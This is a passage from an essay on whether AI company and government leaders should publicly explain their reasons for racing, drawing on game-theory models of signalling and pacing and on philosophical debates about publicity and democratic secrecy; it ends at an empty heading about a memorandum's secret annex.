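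Admitting doubts may also help. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. In this version, a state chooses less safety when its rival minds less, because it expects the rival to be less careful. A leader who convinces his rival that he dreads an accident should therefore give the rival room to be more careful, but he has to show that the dread affects what he does.

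### Why a hostile statement can be informative

Trager, one of the three economists and political scientists behind this model, had earlier studied how governments learn about each other's motives. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) begins with an exchange in 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private and Germany gave up nothing by sending it, so on most theories Russia should have ignored it. Instead, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary from then on.

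Russia believed the reply because giving it was dangerous for Germany. Even a veiled threat might have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's great enemy. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken the risk. Trager argues that hostile statements are generally informative because they may provoke countermeasures, and only a government that cares a good deal about the issue will take that risk.

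In Trager's model, one state may threaten another, and the target can give way, press on, or prepare for war and perhaps attack first. In one example, the target initially sees a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. The other state knows that 34% of possible targets would respond to a threat by arming and going to war, so it makes one only if war would do it fairly little harm. A threat therefore raises the target's estimate to 31%, and without one it falls to zero. The target gives way 66% of the time after a threat and never without one.

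Judging by Trager's simulations, openness about hostile intentions seems to reduce the risk of war on average, but some pairs of rivals would do slightly better without it. In the worked example, the first state makes a threat 46% of the time and 34% of targets respond with war, so war breaks out in about 16% of cases. If the two states could not communicate, the target would press on unprepared, and war would follow only in the 14% of cases where the first state was willing to fight.

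Trager also explains how silence can lead to war. A state determined to fight may believe that its target is just as determined but does not suspect an attack. It then does better to say nothing and catch the target unprepared, even though some targets would have given way if they had known of its determination. Trager's example is Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. Had Israel threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences and kept building. A government that understands this will take little comfort from a rival's silence, because a harmless rival and one planning a surprise would both keep quiet.

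This is good evidence that cheap talk can change what an adversary believes, but weaker evidence that candour will slow a race. Trager counts wars, and in his account new weapons and new alliances help make a threat believable. He suggests that American threats in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s may partly explain when China decided to pursue nuclear weapons. A hostile statement about AI could similarly make war less likely but intensify the race, if Beijing responded by building more data centres.

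In Trager's model, a speaker who threatens to fight if the target takes some action also promises not to fight if it doesn't, so the target can avoid a fight by giving way. "America Must Win the AI War" contains no such promise. China could comply only by losing, so a Chinese government that takes the statement seriously has little to do except prepare.

### Stating the terms for slowing down

A statement of terms would supply the missing half. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written shortly after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such terms could hold without government intervention. They focus on profit-seeking companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

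Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a top speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only once the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race and cannot settle into permanent pacing, which means moving only as fast as safety research. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. A firm that expects its rival to race no matter what does best by racing too, although both firms would earn more if they paced.

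Candour could be useful in this middle range, because the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. One strategy that sustains pacing is to pace until the rival races, and then to race permanently. A chief executive who publicly commits to this strategy tells competitors what they will gain by pacing and lose by racing. If the executive stays silent, competitors have to guess, and one that guesses wrongly may start a race that neither firm wanted.

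In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead may stop and let the other catch up, and then the two move together. Amodei's published terms are less generous because they make any slowdown conditional on an American lead.

Each firm must also be able to see whether the other is keeping to the terms. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag, because the firm uses new models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a six-month lag allows a secret lead worth three months of full-speed work.

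An example shows how this can undo cooperation. It uses some of the values from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations: a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3 and *g* is 1/2. It adds a constant risk of disaster of 0.8 per unit of time whenever the leading firm outruns safety research. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm, while racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.43 if it never notices. The firms can sustain pacing only if the rival's lag in noticing is shorter than about 0.35 units of time. At lower risk, pacing may fail however short the lag, and at higher risk it can survive any lag.

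Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model. They suggest having an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems. Amodei proposed much the same in September.

The finding that public information is dangerous in a close and decisive race comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which states choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so each can punish the other for speeding up. Openness about progress looks valuable between rivals who are trying to keep to an understanding, but dangerous between close rivals who have none. A leader who discloses how close the race is should therefore also say on what terms he would slow down.

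Stated terms give little assurance until someone can check them. In the Intelligence Rising games, players often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down, and those running companies stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Real executives may be more honest than people playing a game, but a Chinese official would be unwise to count on it. The case for conditional candour is much stronger when the speaker also lets outsiders inspect what they are doing.

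### Private reassurance and public pledges

A leader can reassure a rival in private. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) compares private and public messages in a model of two groups that meet repeatedly. The payoffs have the same structure as those in Game A, but some groups are "bad" and always fight. In each round, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older member may first send a private reassurance, which lowers his own payoff. The younger member later remembers only whether the other side seemed to fight, and he is sometimes wrong.

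Sending the message has to require a moderate sacrifice. If the sacrifice is too small, bad groups send the message as well, and it no longer shows that the sender is peaceable. If it is too large, nobody sends the message. With a moderate sacrifice, peaceable members who have had an alarming experience send it some of the time, which makes new conflicts less likely to start. The message does not shorten conflicts that have already begun, because those end only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If people make that mistake 5% of the time, a conflict lasts 20 rounds on average.

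In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, publicity can make either peace or conflict permanent. Reassurances sometimes leak, and everyone then learns whether peace followed. In one equilibrium, the first public success convinces later generations that reassurance works, and they keep the peace for good. In another, a public failure convinces them it doesn't, and they fight for good. Both equilibria can exist under the same conditions, even when leaks are rare, and the model cannot predict which one a real pair of rivals would reach. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where institutions can rally people around a first success, and private channels elsewhere.

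Few people would expect one success to win lasting trust between Washington and Beijing. If an American company publicly offered to slow down and a Chinese competitor used the time to catch up, opponents of restraint would cite the episode for years. Opponents in Beijing would do the same if the American company turned out to have kept training in secret. This is a reason to make the first public offer small and easy to check.

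Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also find that a free message conveys nothing in their basic model, because peaceable and bad senders both want the other side to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström find that cheap talk can bring peace, but in their model the leaders exchange messages, while in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's only one side speaks. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov note that a reply from the listener could make free messages informative in their model too, as could a very small burden that weighs more heavily on bad senders. A leader who announces his terms for slowing down might create such a burden by inviting inspectors in, since an inspection is more awkward for a company that means to cheat.

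American officials could therefore privately give their Chinese counterparts much of the reassurance that secrecy prevents. They could say what they fear and when they would stop racing, with less risk that a failed offer would harden opinion on both sides. But American voters would not hear those reasons, and might keep hearing only that their country has to win.

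## The case that leaders owe their reasons whatever rivals do

A leader who reassures Beijing in private and gives his own voters only slogans may slow the race, but he keeps his reasons from people whose lives he is putting at risk. Some people who argue that leaders should state their reasons publicly think this secrecy wrongs those people even if it makes them safer. They usually start from a test that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795).

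### Kant's test

Kant held that any action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the general rule on which someone acts, is incompatible with being made public. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), a series of posts on a blog about Kant, distinguishes two arguments for this. One is that a maxim is unjust if stating it openly would defeat its purpose. The other is that a maxim is unjust if stating it openly would inevitably arouse everyone's opposition, because Kant thought only a maxim that threatens everyone with injustice could provoke such opposition.

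One of Kant's examples closely resembles race reasoning. He considers whether weaker states may join to attack a neighbour whose power they fear, before it has done them any harm, on the assumption that it will oppress them because it can. If they announced this maxim, the stronger state would strike first or split their alliance, so they would bring on the evil they feared sooner and more surely. Kant concluded that they had no right to attack, whereas critics of race talk, who describe much the same sequence, mostly conclude that leaders should talk differently.

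The maxim behind racing is roughly to build dangerous AI before a rival does, even at some risk to everyone. Leaders have openly stated something close to this and carried on. Amodei has publicly described how AI could soon cause a catastrophe, and his company still builds it. But Kant said that passing his publicity test does not prove a maxim just, since a state with decidedly superior power has no need to hide its plans. Axel Gosseries, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), notes the awkward consequence that a stronger despot can get more maxims past the test. The public may have let AI companies continue because it accepts the risk, or because it cannot stop them.

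Gosseries reads Kant as having an ideal, rational public in mind. Such a public might accept the maxim if it thought a reckless rival would otherwise build the same technology, and would probably reject it if it thought the rival was not racing. It would include citizens of countries outside the race, who would suffer from an accident but might gain little from an American or Chinese victory.

### Which reactions count as objections

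Openly stating the maxim could defeat it in two ways. Voters might hear that a company is gambling with their lives and get their representatives to stop it. Or a competitor might learn from the statement how close the technology is and build it first. Kant's wording covers both cases, but only the voters would be objecting to an injustice.

Gosseries illustrates the difficulty with a police raid on the mafia. If the police announced the date, the gangsters would hide and the raid would fail, but nobody would call the raid unjust for that reason. David Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) defends Kant's test but allows for such cases. Coates (1998), in a review of *The Theory of Institutional Design*, reports that one of Luban's own examples is a government that keeps the date of a currency devaluation secret.

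Luban proposes asking why publicity would defeat a policy, a solution Gosseries considers sound. The defeat is a sign of injustice only if its cause rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Voters who refuse to risk their lives for someone else's victory have such grounds. A competitor who copies a technique to make money does not, so his success is not evidence of whether the policy was just.

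It is harder to judge whether a rival government's response is an objection to the policy. Suppose an American statement convinces Beijing that Washington wants permanent dominance, and Beijing speeds up to prevent it. Beijing is then partly protesting against a threat. In Kant's similar example, a large state wants to annex a small one that divides its territory, but cannot say so because other small states would unite against it. If Beijing instead speeds up because it sees a chance to dominate others, it is not objecting to the American policy. To meet Kant's challenge, a leader who says he cannot explain himself because China would race must therefore also show that China would have no good reason to race.

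The result also depends on how the maxim is worded. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* responds to Gosseries's raid example by pointing out that it includes the exact date. Police could announce that raids are coming without ruining them, and the gangsters might commit fewer brazen crimes in the meantime. Similarly, an AI company could keep its training methods secret while stating the policy they serve. The provocation argument would require much more secrecy, because the reasons for the policy would also have to stay secret.

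Vague wording can let a maxim pass the publicity test too easily. "Protect the country with the best technology available" would pass however widely it was publicized, because it leaves out the risk. Gosseries imagines courts whose real aim is peace, but which keep the peace better if people think their aim is justice. Judges could hardly announce that policy, but they could announce a more general rule that lets officials present one legitimate goal as another when doing so works better. A company that talked about curing diseases while racing to beat China could use the same rule to justify itself. The test is therefore useful only if the maxim includes what the people affected would most want to know.

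### Why leaders should actually speak

A leader could apply Kant's publicity test, decide that his maxim passes, and tell nobody. Luban's practical answer, quoted by Gosseries, is that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will have to.

John Stuart Mill's 1861 argument about voting is more direct. He said that people should vote "under the eye and criticism of the public" because a vote is a form of power over others. Gosseries notes that Mill thought voters were accountable even to people without a vote, who in his day included women. An executive who decides how much risk of catastrophe to accept has far more power over strangers than a voter does, and they can't vote him out. By Mill's reasoning, those strangers, including people in China, have at least as strong a claim to hear his reasons.

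Mill allowed exceptions only of "a strikingly exceptional character". He thought the secret ballot might be the smaller evil where powerful people could coerce voters. That exception protects the weak from the strong, so the head of a large AI company would have trouble claiming it.

People need to know the reasons for racing to contest the risk. A company that talks only about AI's great benefits invites people to ask for them sooner. If it admits that it is accepting a chance of disaster because of China, people can ask how it estimated that chance, whether anyone has tried to reach an agreement with Beijing, and who gave the company the right to decide.

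Some of the people who are owed reasons may know that those reasons are wrong. The argument for racing depends on a factual claim about the rival, and well-informed people disagree about whether China is racing. An official who mistakenly believes that it is, and acts on that belief in secret, will hear few corrections. If he states the belief openly, China specialists and the Chinese themselves can challenge his evidence.

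However, speaking in public can make people reason worse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*, Gosseries cites research suggesting that open bargaining encourages representatives to take overly aggressive positions, and he mentions the public's dislike of hesitation. Executives who expect headlines may leave out their doubts, the part of their reasoning that most needs discussion. Gosseries also suggests that civil servants may say awkward things instead of writing them down if they know that citizens can request their documents. A duty to give reasons will therefore work better if someone can question the speakers and inspect what they do.

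Kant also argued that any maxim that needs publicity to succeed must agree with both justice and politics, because it can work only by removing the public's distrust. An offer to slow down if others do fits fairly well, since competitors cannot respond to terms they have never heard. But a private message might be enough if there is only one rival. Threats also need an audience, so needing publicity is weak evidence that a policy is just.

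### Who judges the danger of speaking?

A leader who keeps quiet can always say that an explanation would speed up the race. Others will find this claim hard to assess because they don't know what he would have said. He also benefits if they believe him, because voters who haven't heard his reasons are less likely to demand regulation or to ask why his company should profit from a risk they bear.

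Luban raises a similar objection to governments that hide even their reasons for secrecy. In a passage that Gosseries quotes, he says that officials in such governments "conceal the very fact that they have awarded this permission to themselves", which puts their decisions beyond the usual checks and balances. In Coates's summary, Luban would give up publicity only if society could select "the Wise", who would reliably act in the public's best interest. If the people in charge are no wiser or kinder than everyone else, they should not hide things from the public for the public's own good. Voters did not choose the heads of AI companies, and those companies' income depends on how fast they build.

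The excuse that openness would provoke rivals is particularly weak for leaders who talk about the race when it suits them. A company that lobbies Washington by saying America must beat China has already revealed the alarming part of its reasoning to Beijing. It would have to explain why its doubts and its terms for slowing down are too provocative to publish when that message was not.

Still, the danger may be real even if a leader benefits from silence. That benefit is a reason for someone else to judge how large the danger is, as would happen under Thompson's second-order publicity.

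### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

The most serious reply to the case for disclosure is that if disclosure makes a catastrophe more likely, it harms the people who were entitled to the reasons. This reply has a basis in the work of Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who judged actions by their effect on total happiness. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may conceivably be right to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do openly.

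Sidgwick was thinking mainly of exceptions to moral rules. Breaking a useful rule now and then may do some good as long as few people do it, just as a single traveller can safely cross a bridge that a marching army might break. Publicly defending the exception could encourage too many people to break the rule. Sidgwick even thought it best to keep fairly quiet about the idea that secrecy can make an action right.

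An AI leader who worries that a rival will take less care is reasoning much as Sidgwick did when he worried that people would follow a bad example, though with AI the stakes could be much higher. A voter may have a right to an explanation, but she also has an interest in staying alive, and giving her the explanation could put her life at risk.

Whether a leader makes catastrophe less likely by explaining himself depends on how strongly rivals react and how likely the public is to force a safer policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if he keeps quiet. If he explains himself, rivals hurry and the chance rises to 12%, unless the public responds by forcing a safer policy, which would bring it down to 5%. If the public succeeds with probability *p*, the overall chance after he speaks is 12 − 7*p* per cent, so speaking is safer only if *p* is above 2/7, or about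 29%. If the rivals' reaction would raise the chance only to 10.5%, speaking is safer as long as *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Someone who thinks voters have almost no influence over AI companies can't defend disclosure by arguing that it makes people safer. They can still argue that people are entitled to know the reasons, even if the public would be slightly safer not knowing them. Many adults would accept somewhat more danger in return for a say in it. But they would also be accepting that danger for everyone else, including people who would prefer to know less and be safer.

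Sidgwick would probably have distrusted most leaders who used his argument. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that approving a secret exception would do no harm. He generally wanted wrongdoing exposed, since people cannot disapprove of what they don't know about, and he warned that concealment damages a person's habit of telling the truth. He observed that when a profession relaxes ordinary moral rules for itself, it usually does so more "for the convenience of individuals" than for the good of the community. AI executives who exempt themselves from explaining their decisions invite the same suspicion.

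A leader in a race also cannot assume that his secrecy will stay an exception, because his rival has the same motive for it. Sidgwick did accept some exceptions that applied to anyone in certain unusual circumstances, such as lying about how one voted in a secret ballot. An American leader who justified secrecy this way would have to accept Chinese leaders hiding their reasons too, and each side would then have to guess what the other wanted.

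Philosophers still disagree about Sidgwick's view. Bernard Williams condemned it as "Government House utilitarianism", alluding to colonial governors who kept their principles from the people they ruled. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's conduct to others. These arguments are about morality in general, so they do not settle what a government or company should disclose. On that question, Kogelmann complains in *Government House Moral Theory* (2021) that those who forbid officials to hide their reasons have offered little argument for the ban.

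### What each side must show

Defenders of silence need evidence that stating the reasons for racing would make the race more dangerous than American actions already do, since Beijing draws its own conclusions from those actions. They also have to show that this added danger outweighs any benefit from public scrutiny, and that people with nothing to gain from silence agree. Even then, leaders would have no excuse for withholding the reasons they could safely give.

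Anyone who thinks leaders must give their reasons whatever rivals do has to explain why people's right to hear them outweighs the harm that may result. If they argue that scrutiny will make AI safer, they need evidence that voters or legislators can change what the companies do. If they rely on the right alone, they have to say how much extra danger it is worth. Few people would insist on a speech that was certain to start a war, and even Mill allowed exceptions. A strong presumption that leaders should explain themselves is easier to defend. Under it, leaders could stay silent only if they convinced someone who does not profit from their silence.

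## Thompson's middle course: secrecy authorised in public

People can permit a secret without knowing what it is. Suppose a town council debates whether the police may use unmarked cars to catch speeding drivers, votes to allow it and publishes the rule. Drivers then know that the cars are on the roads, and why, but not what they look like or where they wait. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) defends state secrets of roughly this kind.

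### A conflict within democracy

Some policies work only while the people they affect can't see the details. If the police published the position of every unmarked car, drivers would slow down only near those cars. Yet Thompson also holds that "democracy requires that citizens be able to hold officials accountable", which they cannot do without knowing what officials are doing and why. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) quotes this passage and finds two problems in it. Citizens seem unable to authorise a policy they know nothing about, and they cannot call officials to account for misusing it.

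Thompson says the conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself" (quoted in Sagar 2007, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*), so it is more than a matter of weighing safety against democracy. The townspeople voted for safer roads. A police chief who publishes the cars' positions defeats their decision, but if he hides everything, they can't find out whether he is carrying it out. That approach also leaves open who should do the weighing. If the chief decides alone and in private how much to hide, that decision is secret too.

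Mokrosinska has since given another reason to distrust weighing citizens' rights against public security, in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Such weighing often ends in deadlock, which is usually resolved by setting a threshold of danger below which the right to know prevails. But officials can argue for lowering the threshold whenever an unforeseen threat appears, so in time it stops restraining anyone. The British government, for example, used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold the minutes of Cabinet meetings about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner objected that the most significant Cabinet meetings would always count as exceptional.

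### Hiding less, or for less time

A government can often ease the conflict by hiding less. The police could publish how many unmarked cars they have and which roads they patrol, and keep only each day's positions secret. They could also release those positions a month later, so residents could check whether the chief had sent every car to the same neighbourhood.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, put great faith in delayed publication. As Sagar recounts, he thought the harm from revealing a secret would eventually end, while the benefit of public scrutiny never would. But he admitted that defence and foreign relations hardly allow a time limit. Modern states set long limits. The Netherlands must declassify its secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years, according to Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), and Poland reviews its files every five years.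 A file released after 25 years is still useful to historians, but it comes too late to help a driver whom the police fined unfairly.

Making secrecy partial or temporary does not settle who authorised it. A chief who can decide alone to publish after a month can also extend the delay to ten years without anyone's permission.

### What has to be public

Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann had earlier distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). A secret is shallow if citizens know that the government is withholding something but not what it is. It is deep if they don't know the secret exists. The council's unmarked cars are a shallow secret. If the chief had bought them with money meant for road repairs and told his officers to deny that they existed, the cars would be a deep secret.

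Gutmann and Thompson accept secrecy about a policy's details only if the government makes the policy itself public and admits that it is withholding the details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. The aim, in a phrase Sagar quotes, is to give citizens an "opportunity to challenge the keepers of secrets".

Three years later Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". In the town, the first-order secret is where the cars are, and the second-order question is whether the police may keep it. According to Mokrosinska, Thompson requires officials to admit that they are keeping secrets, give their reasons in terms of general policy, and disclose how they adopt and pursue secret policies. The police may therefore withhold why a car is outside a particular school this morning, but they must explain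 why the town has unmarked cars.

This much openness need not ruin the policy. Suppose drivers know that the police watch one in twenty stretches of road, chosen at random. A driver who speeds on ten stretches knows he has about a 40% chance of passing a police car. If he also knew which stretches were being watched, he could reduce that chance to zero.

Public approval does not guarantee that a secret policy is just. Sagar points out that under Gutmann and Thompson's criterion, a government that wanted secret prisons would have to seek approval to have them, but not for the details of each one. A frightened public might well approve. Second-order publicity would then show who was responsible for the prisons, but the prisoners could still have a strong complaint.

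### Consent that citizens actually give

Thompson remarks that citizens may well be willing, "if they had the opportunity", to consent to policies that publicity would undermine. Mokrosinska quotes this in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* and reads it as an implicit appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. Officials can apply that standard in private, as they can Kant's test, whereas second-order publicity requires them to put the question of secrecy to the public and accept the answer.

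A police chief who only asks himself whether reasonable drivers would approve of his cars will nearly always conclude that they would. Sagar imagines adding a lie detector to this private test to show whether an official truly believes that informed citizens would approve. If the official passed and the policy later did harm, people would at least know that his mistake was honest. But a chief can sincerely believe that his neighbours would approve and still be badly wrong about what they want.

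Thompson explained why in an earlier book, *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987). People start from premises that are too contestable to settle by "assumptions about human nature, shared beliefs and interests under hypothetical conditions". One resident may have lost a child to a speeding driver, while another thinks the police should never hide from the public. In an open debate they might agree on a policy the chief would never have thought of, such as allowing the cars near schools and banning them elsewhere.

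Actual consent also creates obligations. In one of Mokrosinska's examples, a woman looking forward to a surprise party asks a friend to keep the arrangements secret. The friend then has a right to hide a letter about them, and the woman has a duty not to read it. If she had never agreed to the secret, she would have been free to look. Similarly, residents whose council openly approved unmarked cars have some reason not to post the cars' positions online.

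Few residents will have voted on the rule themselves, and some will have opposed it. They consented only in the sense that they elected the council and can replace it. But because they know about the rule, they can withdraw their consent by campaigning to repeal it, which they could not do if the chief had only imagined that they consented.

### Does a secret policy need this kind of permission?

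Mokrosinska agrees with Thompson that democracies may keep shallow secrets, but she thinks part of the problem he is trying to solve does not exist. In her view, political authority is content-independent, meaning that people have a duty to obey a decision because the right body made it, not because it was the best one. For example, drivers must obey a 50 km/h speed limit even if they would have preferred 60. If everyone obeyed only the limits they agreed with, there would be little point in having a council set them.

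On this view, citizens authorise a power to make decisions within limits such as respect for justice and equality. They do not have to approve each decision's content, so Mokrosinska concludes that they do not have to know it either. Hiding the content therefore does not reduce a policy's authority, and second-order publicity is not needed to restore it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them", which seems to rule out all secret policies. Mokrosinska answers that a policy has to reach only the people whose conduct it is meant to guide. A secret speed limit would be absurd, because drivers could not obey it. But an instruction about where to park an unmarked police car can be kept from the public, because it is addressed to police officers, who know about it. She defends the secrecy of foreign intelligence programmes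 in the same way.

Her argument does not extend to deep secrets. When a government labels a document classified, it tells citizens not to look for the contents. It cannot tell them that about a programme whose existence it conceals, and they cannot demand that it account for a programme they have never heard of. Mokrosinska applies this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. She says that even if the country's survival justified hiding the project, the secrecy was still undemocratic, just as breaking into someone's car to take an accident victim to hospital is still a wrong.

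Thompson's best reply is that Mokrosinska ends up requiring most of second-order publicity too, since she also says citizens must know that secrets exist and under what rules officials keep them. They still disagree, mainly about whether officials must give reasons. Suppose the council lawfully allows the police to "use concealed methods" and never explains why. On Mokrosinska's account, the permission could still have full authority because it came from the right body, but Thompson would find it inadequate. Thompson seems to have the stronger case, because Mokrosinska herself says that a policy loses its authority if it violates justice or equality, and residents can hardly judge whether an unexplained power does so.

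### General approval and particular abuses

Mokrosinska takes the problem of accountability more seriously, and thinks second-order publicity solves only part of it. Residents who approve of unmarked cars are judging a general policy. If the chief sends the cars only to the district that voted against the mayor, the residents cannot see that. Thompson conceded in 1987 that people who judge a general policy often miss what is most controversial about its application.

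Thompson could fairly answer that he and Gutmann never thought general approval was enough, since they also wanted citizens to review the details afterwards. But that review may come too late, so Mokrosinska adds committees that can inspect secrets while a policy is still in force. She wants opposition parties to have seats on them and cites Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns as chair. A small group could also see the information first and decide whether to pass it on to a larger one. In the town, an opposition councillor might read the log of the cars' positions every week.

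Emergencies are harder to cover with a public rule. In her Blog of the APA essay, Mokrosinska argues that no rule can specify in advance every situation in which officials may break the rules. If the government can set a rule aside whenever it declares an emergency, the rule hardly limits it. She concludes that necessity cannot authorise secrecy. At most, citizens may later find no reason to regret what officials did. Following the philosopher David Owen, she calls this vindication and distinguishes it from justification, which requires reasons that someone could give beforehand.

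Suppose the council has banned unmarked cars outside private homes, but the chief secretly puts one outside a suspected kidnapper's house. If the police find the child, the town may be glad he did it, although nobody had authorised him. Thompson can accept this, because a public rule does not have to permit every emergency measure, and it can require the chief to report what he did to the council within a week. Citizens also cannot decide whether they regret a secret they never learn about, so the chief can be vindicated only if someone eventually discloses what he did.

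### Who checks the people who keep the secrets?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that Thompson's conditions would restrain a dishonest government. Stating the reasons for a secret can do harm, because some intelligence operations are useful only while nobody knows they exist. The executive normally judges how much an explanation would reveal, but its conduct is what citizens want to check, and it can use the danger of disclosure as an excuse for saying nothing.

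If citizens insist on reasons, they may get only very general ones. Sagar gives the example of American intelligence spending. The Constitution requires a public account of government expenditure, but for half a century before he wrote, officials repeatedly refused requests for even general information about the agencies' budget. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, and soon lead to descriptions of secret activities.

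Thompson could reply that someone outside the executive should decide how much explanation is safe, and that the public should know who that is. Sagar thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders depend on the executive for their information. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned from the press that the president had authorised wiretapping without warrants. American judges may examine classified documents when someone sues for their release, but a 1992 review cited by Sagar found that they had sided with the government in nearly all of the hundreds of cases it covered.

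Overseers who see everything may still be untrustworthy. A committee member who discovers wrongdoing cannot announce it, since the point of a committee is that no single member decides what to reveal. A majority from the president's party may protect him, and a majority from the opposition may reveal a necessary secret to embarrass him. Sagar's main point is that citizens cannot tell whether either is happening. Mokrosinska's proposals would make collusion harder, but residents would still have to take the opposition councillor's word for what the log contained.

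Secrecy can also distort the public debate in which citizens are supposed to give their permission. Alberto Gonzales, then US attorney general, said the wiretapping had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. A police chief might similarly tell the council that unmarked cars prevented six deaths last year but that the details are confidential. Councillors could approve the cars for a trial period and compare accidents on roads with and without them. Thompson's approach works well for the cars because the results are public even though the methods are not. Wiretapping is harder to assess this way because terrorist attacks that never happened are much harder to count.

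Unmarked cars are also an easy case because every driver who gets a fine learns where a car was waiting. A local newspaper could collect the fines, map them and see whether the police were targeting one district, without asking the chief. People whose telephones the government taps, however, usually never find out. Second-order publicity is therefore more reliable when outsiders can gather evidence of the secret activity themselves than when the secret-keepers hold all of it.

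Reviewing the details later does not fully solve this problem, because the government also controls when the details are released. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of former presidents. Historians expected Reagan's papers to cover the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal whose main figures included Bush's father and senior members of Bush's own administration.

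In practice, Sagar argues, Americans learned about warrantless wiretapping and the secret transfer of prisoners through leaks to newspapers. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because readers cannot check an anonymous source, nobody elected the reporters, and a government that legalised leaking would invite its officials to disobey it. He thinks competition between news organisations might keep them reasonably honest, but he leaves open whether the benefits of leaks outweigh the harm.

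Thompson's best answer is that a public rule makes leaks more useful and less dangerous. If the council has permitted unmarked cars only near schools, an officer who reveals that the chief also uses them to follow journalists can show that the chief broke the rule, without revealing where the cars are today. Without the rule, people would first have to argue about whether the chief had done anything wrong. But Sagar is right that the rule would not have uncovered the abuse. Thompson's conditions help citizens judge which secrets officials are entitled to keep, but they cannot ensure that anyone will notice when officials keep secrets they are not entitled to.

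### Friendlier revisions

Some of these weaknesses look less serious if publicity was never meant to work alone. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a doctoral thesis that Thompson supervised, Bruno (2017) argues that secrecy and transparency complement each other. He derives both qualified duties to disclose and qualified permissions to conceal from ideals of representation, liberty and equality, and thinks concealment can be legitimate in deliberation and dissent. The officer who reports the chief, for example, may need to stay anonymous in order to expose what the chief has kept secret.

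Bruno also thinks that forcing officials to publish information is rarely enough. A log of the cars' positions means little to residents until someone compares it with a map of accidents, and the chief will offer his own flattering interpretation. Bruno therefore proposes adversarial practices for challenging unjustified secrecy, and he stresses the need to interpret what officials release. This partly answers Sagar, because people with a motive to find fault are less likely to accept the chief's account, though they too need some evidence from outside the chief's control.

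People are also inconsistent about whose secrets they want to see. In 2016 the FBI published files from its investigation of Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, citing transparency. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the bureau did not do the same for its inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis. Bruno uses the episode to show how easily citizens demand openness from politicians they dislike and excuse those they support. This is a good reason to settle the rules on secrecy before anyone knows whose secrets they will protect, as Thompson's approach allows.

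A minimalist conception of publicity requires less than Thompson's version. Officials may conceal the content of a policy if they openly give good reasons for concealing it, and citizens judge those reasons case by case. This is more flexible than a fixed rule and might cope better with emergencies. But if a press statement from the police chief is enough to satisfy it, residents hear his reasons without having any say in the decision. Thompson's version also requires a known process through which citizens can hold someone responsible.

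Public authorisation of secrecy is easiest to picture where voters can remove the people in charge. Bruno argues that private actors also have duties of transparency, but a private company's customers and neighbours usually have no council through which to permit or forbid its secrecy.

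## Could race reasoning be kept secret with public authority?

American presidents already keep part of their AI policy secret and openly admit it. In October 2024 Joe Biden signed the White House's public *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and attached a classified annex. How closely such an arrangement matches Thompson's second-order publicity depends on who permitted the secrecy, what reasons they gave and who else can see the classified material.

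### A public memorandum with a secret annex

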